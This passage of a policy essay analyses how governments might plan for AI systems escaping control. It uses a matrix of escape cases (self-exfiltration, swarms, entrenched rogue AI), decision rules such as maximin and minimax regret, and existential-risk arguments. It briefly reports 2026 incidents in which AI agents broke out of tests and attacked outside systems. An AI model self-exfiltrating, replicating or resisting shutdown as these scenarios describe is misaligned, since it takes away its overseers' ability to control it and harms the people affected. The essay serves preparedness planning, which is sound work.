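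Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed near-term strategies they tried was robust. They settled on an adaptive strategy, which they named "Safety Valve", and then searched for the futures in which it did worst. Because they used a simplified computer model, the demonstration shows that the procedure can expose a weakness in a plan, but not whether using it would help governments make better decisions.

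### One plan in four kinds of escape

A planner without a simulation can do a rougher version of this test with a few well-chosen cases. Gruetzemacher gives four for adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. The cases combine two levels of the system's strategic capability with two levels of its entrenchment in infrastructure. The last column of the table applies one plan, cutting power at a single data centre, to each case.

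| Case | Capability | Entrenchment | Effect of cutting power to one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue: resists shutdown but cannot seriously challenge its operators | Low | Low | Works, though ending the program would probably do the same with less disruption |
| Self-exfiltration window: has just become independent and has no backup sites yet | High | Low | Works if the operator acts at the right site before a copy starts elsewhere |
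| Swarm: many modest agents copying themselves across clouds and personal devices | Low to moderate | High | Removes a small share of the agents and leaves the rest running |
| Rogue AI: sophisticated, widely embedded and prepared for countermeasures | High | High | Probably fails, and may cut off services that people need |

The plan is most valuable in the self-exfiltration window, when an hour's delay could decide whether the system spreads. In the nuisance case, planners have milder options, and when the system is entrenched, they need a much larger response.

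Cutting power to one data centre would do little against a swarm. If the data centre hosted 0.1% of the agents and the population doubled every week, the swarm would regain its former size about 15 minutes after the power cut. If most of the agents ran on personal devices, even closing many data centres would leave most of the swarm in place.

Gruetzemacher argues that an incident too large for measures at one data centre will probably involve many copies or many cooperating agents, so the necessary response is likely to jump from one site to a great many. Revising the plan to close one data centre after another until the system stops may therefore not work. A government that has prepared only for a single site would have to improvise the rest of the response, including the cooperation of other countries.

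The matrix also assumes that defenders know which case they are in. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, but a nuisance rogue and a self-exfiltration window could look similar in the early hours. That uncertainty makes an early power cut easier to justify, because hesitating during a self-exfiltration window would do far more harm than overreacting to a nuisance rogue.

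Real incidents may not fit the adversarial category either. Gruetzemacher has a separate matrix for accidental loss of control, which includes cases where many AI systems begin to coordinate without anyone intending it. After an accident, defenders can use automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, but measures against an adversary should stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. OpenAI's July incident had features of both, because nobody had designed the coordination between the agents, yet the agents broke into other systems. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service and soon resumed its tests, in effect treating the problem as an accident, and the agents quickly got out again.

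### How scenarios can mislead

The vividness that makes a scenario useful in a workshop can also distort people's judgement of how likely it is. The conjunction rule, a basic law of probability, states that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people break this rule when a detailed combination seems more typical of the world than one of its parts.

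The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts an experiment in which one group of forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. A different group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its event was a special case of the first group's. Each group saw only one statement, so the first group cannot have read its statement as "a suspension without an invasion".

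The second group's answer is partly defensible, because the story about Poland may have drawn its attention to a real route to a diplomatic crisis that the first group had overlooked. Scenarios are largely meant to find such routes. But someone who learns of a new route should raise their estimate of the probability of a diplomatic crisis by any route, and the detailed story can never be more likely than that general event.

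An AI scenario with five details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of about 33% (0.8^5), even though every step sounds probable. A planner should therefore base the budget on the general event, such as "copies are running outside the developer's control", and use the detailed story only to find gaps in the plan.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises could inflate the probabilities that experts gave. Planners can catch the worst inflation by adding up the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios, which cannot total more than 100%. If a team discusses four such kinds of escape at length and its probabilities add up to 140%, some of them are too high.

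Tetlock's research also supports asking experts to consider more than one story. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, his experts almost always calculated the odds as though their own understanding of the world was correct. A second scenario built on a rival view makes it harder for them to ignore the chance that they are wrong. The inflation Tetlock found is a good reason to keep scenarios out of probability estimates, but a weaker reason not to use them to test plans.

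Leaving out an important scenario is harder to correct. Lempert and colleagues consider any choice of three or four scenarios ultimately arbitrary and warn that it will miss many important futures. People prefer stories about one dramatic event, so scenario sets tend to leave out slow changes. Politics can also narrow a set, as when the climate panel's emissions scenarios avoided deeply unpleasant futures because they needed consensus at the United Nations. AI companies and governments planning together might feel similar pressure to leave out a scenario in which one of them conceals an escape.

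Lempert and colleagues respond by generating far more futures, including doubtful ones at first, because analysts can remove an implausible future later but cannot test a plan against one they never created. This helps only if the assumptions behind the futures vary enough. If a simulation of AI escape assumes that spread always requires copying a model's weights, no number of runs will show malicious instructions passing from one AI assistant to another. People who doubt the assumptions therefore need to take part in choosing them.

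Planners also cannot include every scenario that is merely possible. Experts disagree about how likely the United States government is to take over advanced AI development, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) plans for a takeover in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* on the principle that "if it is plausible, it warrants analysis". That standard is sensible for a single study, but planners who applied it to every plausible escape would have no time left to prepare for any of them.

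### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on some 500 events, in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says that forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training taught people to question assumptions, identify driving forces, consider best and worst cases and make their probabilities add up. Collins says there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases helps, and counts the programme as a rare case where it did.

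This is encouraging for a short and cheap intervention. But the tournaments scored people on how accurately they forecast questions that soon had clear answers. Someone planning for AI escape needs to know whether scenarios help an organisation prepare better for something that may never happen, and good forecasting scores are only indirect evidence of that.

Evidence from companies is more relevant but harder to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* describes how about 25 middle and senior managers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce prepared for a three-day workshop in early 2016 on what might affect the company by 2040. Some of the article's authors helped design and run the programme. Shell's story also comes largely from Wack, who led the work. Neither case shows what the company would have done without scenarios, and successful exercises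 are probably more likely to be written up than failed ones. The management magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios struggle to base decisions on them.

Practitioners reply that critics are judging scenarios by the wrong standard. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article says Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack made a similar argument to planners who had tried scenarios and disliked them. He said that most scenarios merely put numbers on obvious uncertainties, and that even good ones achieve little unless managers take part in the thinking.

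The first reply is fair, since a fire drill has not failed just because no fire followed. Wack's is less satisfying, because it lets defenders of the method blame every failure on poor scenarios or inattentive managers. But Wack also counted how many of Shell's decision centres had changed what they were doing, which is a test that scenario planning can fail. After an exercise on AI escape, an outsider could check whether a developer had shortened the delay before its alarms, or whether a government had obtained the authority to close more than one data centre. If neither has changed anything a year later, the exercise has not improved their preparation.

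## How decision rules rank the same plans differently

Scenarios can show that one plan works best if containment holds and another if it fails, but the planner still has to choose between them. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing from a table of plans and their outcomes. People who agree on every figure in the table may still prefer different plans because they use different rules.

### An invented example with three plans

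The following example uses invented numbers. A government has a fixed amount of effort to devote to the danger of AI escape. Plan A puts all of it into containment, plan B splits it between containment and preparing a response, and plan C puts all of it into the response. The world is in one of two states. Either strong barriers are enough to prevent a serious escape, or barriers fail however much effort goes into them. The second state has probability q, which no plan can change.

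| Plan | Loss if strong barriers suffice | Loss if barriers fail whatever is spent | Largest regret | Worst expected loss, q from 1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all effort on containment | 2 | 100 | 50 | 31.4 |
| B: split | 6 | 60 | 10 | 22.2 |
| C: all effort on response | 20 | 50 | 18 | 29 |

Plan C loses 20 even when strong barriers would have been enough, because it never builds them and has to deal with escapes that plan A would have prevented. Plan A loses 100 when barriers fail because it includes no other preparations.

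The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the plan with the best expected value, which here means the lowest expected loss. The planner weights the loss in each state by the probability of that state:

expected loss = (1 − q) × (loss if barriers suffice) + q × (loss if barriers fail).

This gives 2 + 98q for plan A, 6 + 54q for plan B and 20 + 30q for plan C. Plan A is best when q is below about 9%, plan B when q is between about 9% and 58%, and plan C when q is higher.

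Moving from plan A to plan B adds 4 units of loss if strong barriers suffice and prevents 40 if they fail, so the move is worthwhile once the odds of failure are higher than 1 to 10, which is the 9% probability. If both plans' losses after a failure were ten times larger, the break-even probability would fall to about 1%. The estimate of damage, which would include any special weight for human extinction, therefore matters as much as the estimate of q.

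### Rules that use no probabilities

Maximin ignores q altogether. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, set out the rule for losses, where its name is minimax. The planner finds the largest loss each plan could suffer and chooses the plan for which that loss is smallest:

choose the plan a that minimises max over states s of L(a, s),

where L(a, s) is the loss from plan a in state s. The worst losses are 100, 60 and 50, so a maximin planner chooses plan C.

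Wald thought this rule reasonable in general when probabilities for the states do not exist or the decision-maker does not know them. He also proved that, under fairly broad conditions, it leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss with the "least favourable" probabilities. In the three-plan example, these put q at 100%, so a maximin planner makes the same choice as someone who is certain that barriers will fail.

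Wald treated a decision as a game between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Maximin, the rule of choosing the plan with the best worst case, makes good sense against an opponent who will choose whatever hurts you most. An AI system trying to escape might be such an opponent during a confrontation. But it does not choose whether barriers strong enough to hold it are possible, so Wald's comparison gives little support for using maximin to divide a budget.

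The statistician Leonard Savage recommended a different quantity to minimise. Regret is the gap between a plan's loss and the smallest loss that any available plan would have had in the same state:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over plans a′ of L(a′, s).

Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If strong barriers suffice, plan A is best and the regrets are 0 for A, 4 for B and 18 for C. If barriers fail, plan C is best and the regrets are 50 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. The largest regrets are therefore 50 for A, 10 for B and 18 for C, so plan B is the minimax regret choice.

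In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) also follows Wald in letting the decision-maker choose by lottery. Picking plan B with a probability of three quarters and plan C otherwise would reduce the largest expected regret to 7.5, but few governments would choose their emergency plan at random.

### Rules that use a range of probabilities

A planner who cannot defend one value of q may still be able to defend a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, gave this approach a mathematical foundation. Their rule values an option f by its lowest expected utility across a set C of probability distributions:

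value of f = min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P.

When outcomes are measured as losses instead of utility, the planner calculates each plan's highest expected loss across the range and chooses the plan with the lowest one. Suppose the planner can only narrow q to between 1% and 30% from the evidence. All three plans do worse when barriers fail, so the worst case for each is q = 30%. The expected losses at that value are 31.4 for A, 22.2 for B and 29 for C, so the planner chooses B.

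Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions behaves as though following this rule with some set of probabilities. Three of the conditions are common in decision theory. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who finds two options equally good will find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. Ellsberg's urn with unknown contents shows why this is sensible. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black removes the uncertainty, because it gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The fifth is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome must not reverse the preference between them.

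The proof shows that this kind of caution can be consistent and need not be mere nervousness, but it doesn't show which range of probabilities the evidence supports. If the range is a single number, the rule becomes expected value, and if it runs from 0% to 100%, the choice is the same as under maximin.

Ellsberg's own rule, which takes a weighted average of the best guess and the worst reasonable case, falls between the two. With a best guess of 5% and a worst case of 30%, a planner would choose plan A if the weight on the best guess were above about 84%, and plan B otherwise.

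Robust satisficing starts from a standard of what is good enough. Researchers who use RAND's robust decision making often recommend it. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, examine it as a philosophical rule. In their version, the decision-maker chooses the option that is good enough on the largest share of the probability distributions that fit the evidence:

choose the plan a that maximises μ({q in the range : expected loss of a ≤ T}),

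where T is the largest acceptable expected loss and μ measures the size of the set. Suppose T is 15 and every value of q between 1% and 30% counts equally. Plan A is good enough up to a q of about 13%, which covers 42% of the range. Plan B is good enough up to about 17%, or 54% of the range. Plan C always loses at least 20, so it is never good enough. The rule selects plan B.

### Preparing for escape does not require maximin

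In this example, a planner can justify preparing for an AI escape without focusing only on the worst case. Minimax regret, a range of probabilities and ordinary expected value can each lead to plan B, which includes preparation. Maximin, which judges each plan by its worst outcome, rejects plan B because it moves the whole budget away from containment.

The critic would have to be confident that q is below 9% to prefer plan A on expected value. The incidents of 2026 do not show whether q is that low, because better configuration would probably have prevented several of them, and q concerns barriers that fail no matter how much anyone spends.

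*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons for weighting the bad state more heavily than its estimated probability. The first is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable because nobody can state them precisely. The second is risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. For example, a planner who knew that the chance of failure, q, was exactly 5% but gave it double weight would act as if it were 10% and choose plan B. Better evidence about q would weaken the first reason but not the second.

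Plan B does well partly because of the numbers in the table. Splitting the effort gives up only 4 units of protection in the good state and removes 40 units of damage in the bad one. If plan B instead lost 15 in the good state and 90 in the bad one, it would not be the best plan at any value of q, and plan C would rank first under both minimax regret and the 1%–30% range. The argument for a split therefore depends on whether the first efforts at preparation achieve a lot, which is a factual question that can't be settled by choosing a decision rule.

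### Harsanyi's case against maximin

From the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, most theorists who wrote about decisions without probabilities favoured maximin or something close to it. They later turned against it because it led to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known version of this complaint in a review of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to derive principles of justice.

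Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job in New York and death on the way to Chicago. It therefore requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning it would forbid ever crossing a street.

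Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin is discontinuous. A crash should influence the decision less as its probability falls towards zero, but under maximin its influence stays the same until the crash becomes impossible. Maximin has the same defect in the three-plan example. If q were one in a million, plan A would have an expected loss of about 2 and plan C about 20, but a maximin planner would still choose plan C.

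Maximin can also lead people to ignore what they learn. Savage describes an example by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, in which a person watches repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and then states a probability of heads for the next toss. The person pays a fine equal to the square of the stated probability if the coin lands tails, or the square of 1 minus that probability if it lands heads. Answering one half guarantees a fine of a quarter, and no other method has a smaller worst case. Maximin therefore requires that answer even after a thousand heads in a row. Similarly, a maximin planner would stay with plan C after strong barriers had defeated a thousand escape attempts, as long as the table still included a state in which the barriers fail.

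Savage points out that minimax regret avoids this objection. In the coin example, the method that minimises the largest expected regret uses the earlier tosses, and after n tosses that regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²). After 100 tosses it is about 0.002, compared with as much as 0.25 for someone who always answers one half. But the planner must first describe how the evidence would differ between the states. Minimax regret applied to the table of three plans alone selects plan B even if q is one in a million. Plan B is then 4 units worse than the best plan, while maximin's choice, plan C, is 18 units worse.

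A defender of maximin can reply that airlines have records of millions of flights, while nobody has comparable records for q. This answers the job example but not the objection about continuity, because Harsanyi's objection applies to any probability someone is willing to assign, including a rough personal guess. To defend maximin, a planner has to claim that they can't make even a rough judgment, such as that q is probably not tiny or probably not large, and few people who work on AI escape know that little. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only when its choice has about the same expected utility as the best option.

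### How the list of options changes regret

Regret compares each plan with the best alternative, so adding a plan can change how the others rank. Suppose we add plan D, which permanently disconnects essential services from the internet so that an escaped system could do them little harm. Plan D would lose 35 if strong barriers suffice and 40 if they fail.

Plan D is now the best plan when barriers fail. The largest regrets become 60 for plan A, 20 for plan B, 18 for plan C and 33 for plan D. Minimax regret therefore selects plan C instead of plan B, although neither plan has changed. An official who wanted plan C could get it chosen by adding an expensive plan D to the agenda. Under expected value, plan D could rank first if q were high enough, but adding it could never change the order of B and C.

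Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff, and compares the rule to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and so asks for duck instead of chicken. He accepts that a rule with this property cannot identify the best option, but replies that nobody claims it does, and that it can be a practical rule of thumb when people cannot establish what is best.

The change of mind looks less strange when a group is deciding. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose is available. Savage has a version of minimax regret for groups, in which differences between members' opinions replace differences between states. Suppose a developer thinks q is 1% and a regulator thinks it is 30%. Plan B is the best plan by the regulator's estimate and 3.6 units worse than plan A by the developer's. Plan A is 9.2 units worse than the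 best plan by the regulator's estimate, and plan C is 17.3 units worse than the best by the developer's, so plan B is a natural compromise. This is probably the best use of minimax regret in planning for escape, because the parties do not have to agree on q first.

Planners also need to decide whether regret counts when nobody discovers it. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, observes that the usual rule assumes people eventually learn which state they were in. Savage disliked the word "regret" partly because it could suggest that the decision-maker always finds out. Bonanno's alternative counts regret only when people know that another action would have turned out better, which changes the choice in one of the paper's examples. This rule may describe people's feelings well, but it would be a bad standard for AI developers, because a company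 that never looked for escaped copies would have less to regret. Public planners should count the shortfall from the best available action whether or not anyone discovers it.

### Where thresholds and ranges come from

The result of robust satisficing can depend heavily on what counts as good enough. With the threshold at 15, plan B is good enough on the largest share of the range. At 10, plan A wins by 25% of the range to 22%. At 30, plans B and C are both good enough everywhere, so they tie. Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the work on robust decision making about how small a regret has to be, and they presume that users set their own limit.

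Robust decision making usually measures a plan's performance by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available option, so adding an option can change whether the plan is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, such as a minimum income per person, and defend it with an analogy to elections. Each probability that fits the evidence is like a voter who approves every plan that meets the threshold, so adding a plan doesn't take votes from the others.

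The analogy also explains why they do not simply count the probabilities at which each plan is best. With q between 1% and 30%, plan B is best on 72% of the range and plan A on 28%. Suppose officials divide plan B into three slightly different versions, each best on 24% of the range. Plan A would then win. If voters can approve more than one plan, those who approve one version of plan B will usually approve the others too, so dividing it does no harm.

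Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe. Runaway warming that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people found out at the same moment that nothing could have prevented it. The same is true of a permanent loss of control over AI.

A planner who uses a fixed threshold still has to choose it. The planner could set it in terms that the public can debate, for example that hospitals and water supplies must keep working during a month without the internet. That is easier to defend than a number like 15, but people could still disagree about whether a month is the right length. Mogensen and Thorstad stop short of endorsing robust satisficing. They think the most serious obstacle is that some other voting method, with no threshold, might be better.

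A similar complaint applies to probability ranges. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a range of 1% to 5% leads to plan A and a range of 1% to 30% leads to plan B. If one expert's guess raises the top to 60%, plan C wins, 38.0 to 38.4. The rule uses only the top of the range, so a single pessimist can decide the outcome whether most experts are near 2% or near 25%. Mogensen and Thorstad object for this reason that the rule gives extreme probabilities too much influence. A planner who uses it should report which expert or argument set the upper limit, and whether the choice would change without it.

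### The probability that expected value needs

Supporters of the other rules object that expected value requires a figure for q, and nobody has a reliable one. The philosopher John Broome, who considered the same problem in climate policy, advised people to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry about this advice is that the plan that looks best on our best-guess probabilities may be disastrous on others that the evidence has not ruled out. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision*, say that aiming to maximise utility may even be self-deceptive when reliable probabilities are unavailable.

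The worry is fair when a planner uses only a best guess. A planner who guesses 5% will choose plan A without seeing that the possible losses are uneven. Plan A is 9.2 units worse than plan B if the evidence really supports 30%, but plan B is only 3.6 units worse than plan A if it supports 1%.

But to use expected value, a planner only needs to know whether q is above or below 9%, and experts might agree on that while disagreeing about the exact figure. A planner can also average the possible values of q instead of picking the most likely one. If every value between 1% and 30% seems equally plausible, the planner should use the average, 15.5%. The expected losses are then 17.2 for plan A, 14.4 for plan B and 24.7 for plan C, so expected value selects plan B after all, without a special rule for uncertainty.

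This calculation also raises a problem for robust satisficing. To say that plan B is good enough on 54% of the range, the planner had to weight the values of q. Those weights look like probabilities of probabilities, and Savage argued that anyone who has them can average them into a single probability for the event. So a planner who refuses to name one value of q because the evidence is too poor seems to have named one indirectly.

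Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights are not probabilities if no probability in the range is uniquely correct, because the right response to poor evidence may be an imprecise opinion. They are not sure this reply will persuade people, since researchers in the field often describe the probability as unknown, which implies that a correct one exists. The reply fails when planners count states of the world instead of probabilities, because exactly one state is true.

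Savage's argument is strong against planners who have a view about which values of q are more plausible, and they may as well use expected value. The argument is weaker when experts disagree about how escape and spread work and nobody has a good reason to give one account more weight than another. An average of 1% and 30% may not represent anyone's opinion in that case, but the planner can still calculate the break-even probability and ask each expert whether q is above or below it.

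### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Some philosophers accept that maximin is a poor general rule but defend it for a limited class of decisions. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, report growing support for a precautionary principle that applies only to possible catastrophes, and trace it to a seminal paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Gardiner adapted conditions from Rawls, and considers maximin reasonable when all of the following hold:

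- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives have possible outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

No escaped AI system is known to have spread globally, so the probability of such spread is largely unknown. The escapes of 2026 and METR's earlier work on rogue replication make the scenario realistic enough to consider.

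The claim that the planner cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum is much harder to defend. If strong barriers would have sufficed, choosing plan C over plan B means losing 20 instead of 6. The extra 14 units are losses from escapes that the barriers would have stopped, including harm to people. A planner nearly indifferent to that difference would neglect the more common kind of incident to prepare for the rarer one.

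The condition about unacceptable outcomes is also doubtful. Plan A may well lead to an unacceptable loss of 100, but to reject plan B on the same ground, the planner must consider a loss of 60 unacceptable and a loss of 50 acceptable. There might be such a line if society could recover from a loss of 50 but not from a loss of 60. Without such a line, the condition counts against plan A but does not favour plan C over plan B. If no response could help once barriers had failed, plan C would not guarantee a tolerable minimum.

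Gardiner's approach has critics even where its conditions hold. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of such a principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A government that strictly followed one of them might have to give up ordinary goods without limit for ever smaller reductions in the danger. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends related impossibility results to deep uncertainty, which defenders might say is the case the principle is meant for. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects directly to Gardiner, using examples from navigation to argue that several different precautionary practices match people's intuitions better than any single principle.

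Gardiner's conditions fit some small decisions about AI escape better than they fit the whole budget. Suppose an emergency communication system that works without the internet costs 0.1 units and would reduce the loss after a failure by 10 units. The probability that it will be needed is unknown, its cost is too small to matter much, and going without it could be disastrous. Maximin favours buying it. Expected value does too if q is above 1%, so this is the kind of case in which even Harsanyi considered maximin reasonable.

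## Why existential-risk analysis gives the worst outcomes extra weight

In the three-plan example, the planner multiplied losses by probabilities. Most researchers who study existential risk accept that method but think people usually use the wrong numbers. They argue that human extinction is a far greater loss than the number of deaths suggests, that very low estimates of its probability are often too low, and that people who wait for better estimates may prepare too late. These claims are largely independent, so someone who rejects one may still have good reason to prepare for an AI escape.

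### Extinction leaves nobody to learn from it

People usually make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced better monitoring. Nobody could make such a correction after human extinction, and survivors of a permanent loss of control might understand the mistake but be unable to undo it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for giving such outcomes priority in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

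Part of the case for giving extinction extra weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Today the second war would kill about 80 million more people than the first. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Bostrom turned this idea into a rule called maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* restates it as the principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, which ignores probabilities, maxipok ranks actions solely by how likely they are to avoid such a catastrophe.

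Suppose a government can fund only one of two projects. The first would prevent a blackout that is otherwise certain to kill 100,000 people. The second would lower the probability of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the second project would save 80,000 lives on average, so a government that counts only living people should prevent the blackout. Under maxipok, it should choose the second project even if the reduction were a thousand times smaller.

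Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objects that the rule assumes futures fall sharply into two groups, one very good and one very bad. If many futures lie in between, planners should also care about which one occurs. For example, a government might use emergency powers to defeat an escaped AI system and then keep those powers for a century. Under Maxipok, this would be an OK outcome if humanity eventually recovered, so planners would have no reason to prefer a response in which the powers expire by law.

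One reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. Bostrom himself called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. The reader's defence is fair, but it also means that maxipok cannot settle a choice between two responses to an escape when both would avoid extinction.

### How much it is worth to reduce the risk

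Many people who consider preventing extinction overwhelmingly important also think that extinction is quite likely. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second belief weakens the case for the first, because if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably has few centuries left to protect.

Thorstad's simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the world is then

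V = v × (1 − r) / r.

A risk of 20% per century makes the world worth four centuries of human life, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999. Now suppose that a safety measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does not affect later centuries. The measure raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century and all the later ones people can expect. The value of the measure is therefore

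f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Either is worth half a century of human life, which is a lot, but far less than the astronomical figures that would put preventing extinction ahead of every other problem.

The best way to restore those figures is to assume the danger will soon pass. In another of Thorstad's models, the risk stays at 20% for a limited number of centuries and then drops to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 centuries if it lasts twenty. Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a short dangerous period, such as growing wisdom or the settlement of other planets, and finds none convincing.

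Thorstad leaves out one especially relevant reason, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. If so, getting through the next few decades without losing control of AI could be worth a great deal. But this hope is speculative, and planners should not need it to justify an emergency plan.

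Response plans probably don't need this extra weight to be justified. In the simplest model, removing a thousandth of this century's extinction risk is worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of life for everyone on Earth. Few public programmes achieve as much. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures may be cheap enough for their benefits to people alive today to justify them, and that the models do little to challenge those measures. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) identifies three common errors that inflate the value of prevention, and argues that correcting them might threaten the moral case for it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put existential risk above every other cause, but a much smaller one for a government considering a modestly priced response plan.

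### Very low estimates depend on the argument behind them

Suppose a study puts the probability of a catastrophic AI escape at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the study's argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is unsound, and the two cases cannot overlap:

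P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The study provides only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

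P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001.

The probability is about one in ten thousand, or 100,000 times the study's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the study's calculation more precise would hardly change the result. In their own example, Ord and his co-authors use one in a thousand for both guesses, which raises the probability from one in a billion to about one in a million.

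A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though they know that lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

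Particle physics provides a closer parallel. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists examined whether it could destroy the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

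*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the probability of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable. The estimate depends on physicists having understood the physics correctly, and the chance that they have not is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

AI developers have made mistakes of this kind too. Claude was able to attack outsiders during Anthropic's hacking tests because the tests were connected to the internet, though the company believed they were offline.

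#### Objections to the formula

If an argument may be flawed, the true probability could be lower or higher than its estimate. Ord and his co-authors agree that this is so for most estimates. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose somebody argues that advanced AI has a 95% chance of causing extinction. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 10% chance of extinction in that case, the overall probability falls to about 70%.

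A more troubling objection is that the result depends almost entirely on two guesses. If both are 1%, the result is one in ten thousand, but guesses of 0.1% and 0.01% give one in ten million. The formula cannot show which pair is right. It is most useful for showing developers what else they must justify before the public can rely on a very low figure.

Ord and his co-authors use the example of dropping a pencil to explain why the formula doesn't forbid every act, even though no argument that an act is harmless can be perfect. Nobody knows of any way dropping the pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. By contrast, people can describe steps by which an escaped AI system could cause a disaster, and some real systems have already taken the first ones.

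Developers can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by relying on several independent ones. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe when both fail is 1%, the total risk is about one in a million. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider combined the arguments that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about containment are harder to keep independent, because a single configuration error might disable both the barrier and the alarm.

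The correction matters much less when the original estimate is high. If experts think the chance of a disaster is 10%, a small allowance for error might raise it to 10.001%. The formula is therefore useful against the claim that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible, but it adds little for people who already think the risk is several per cent.

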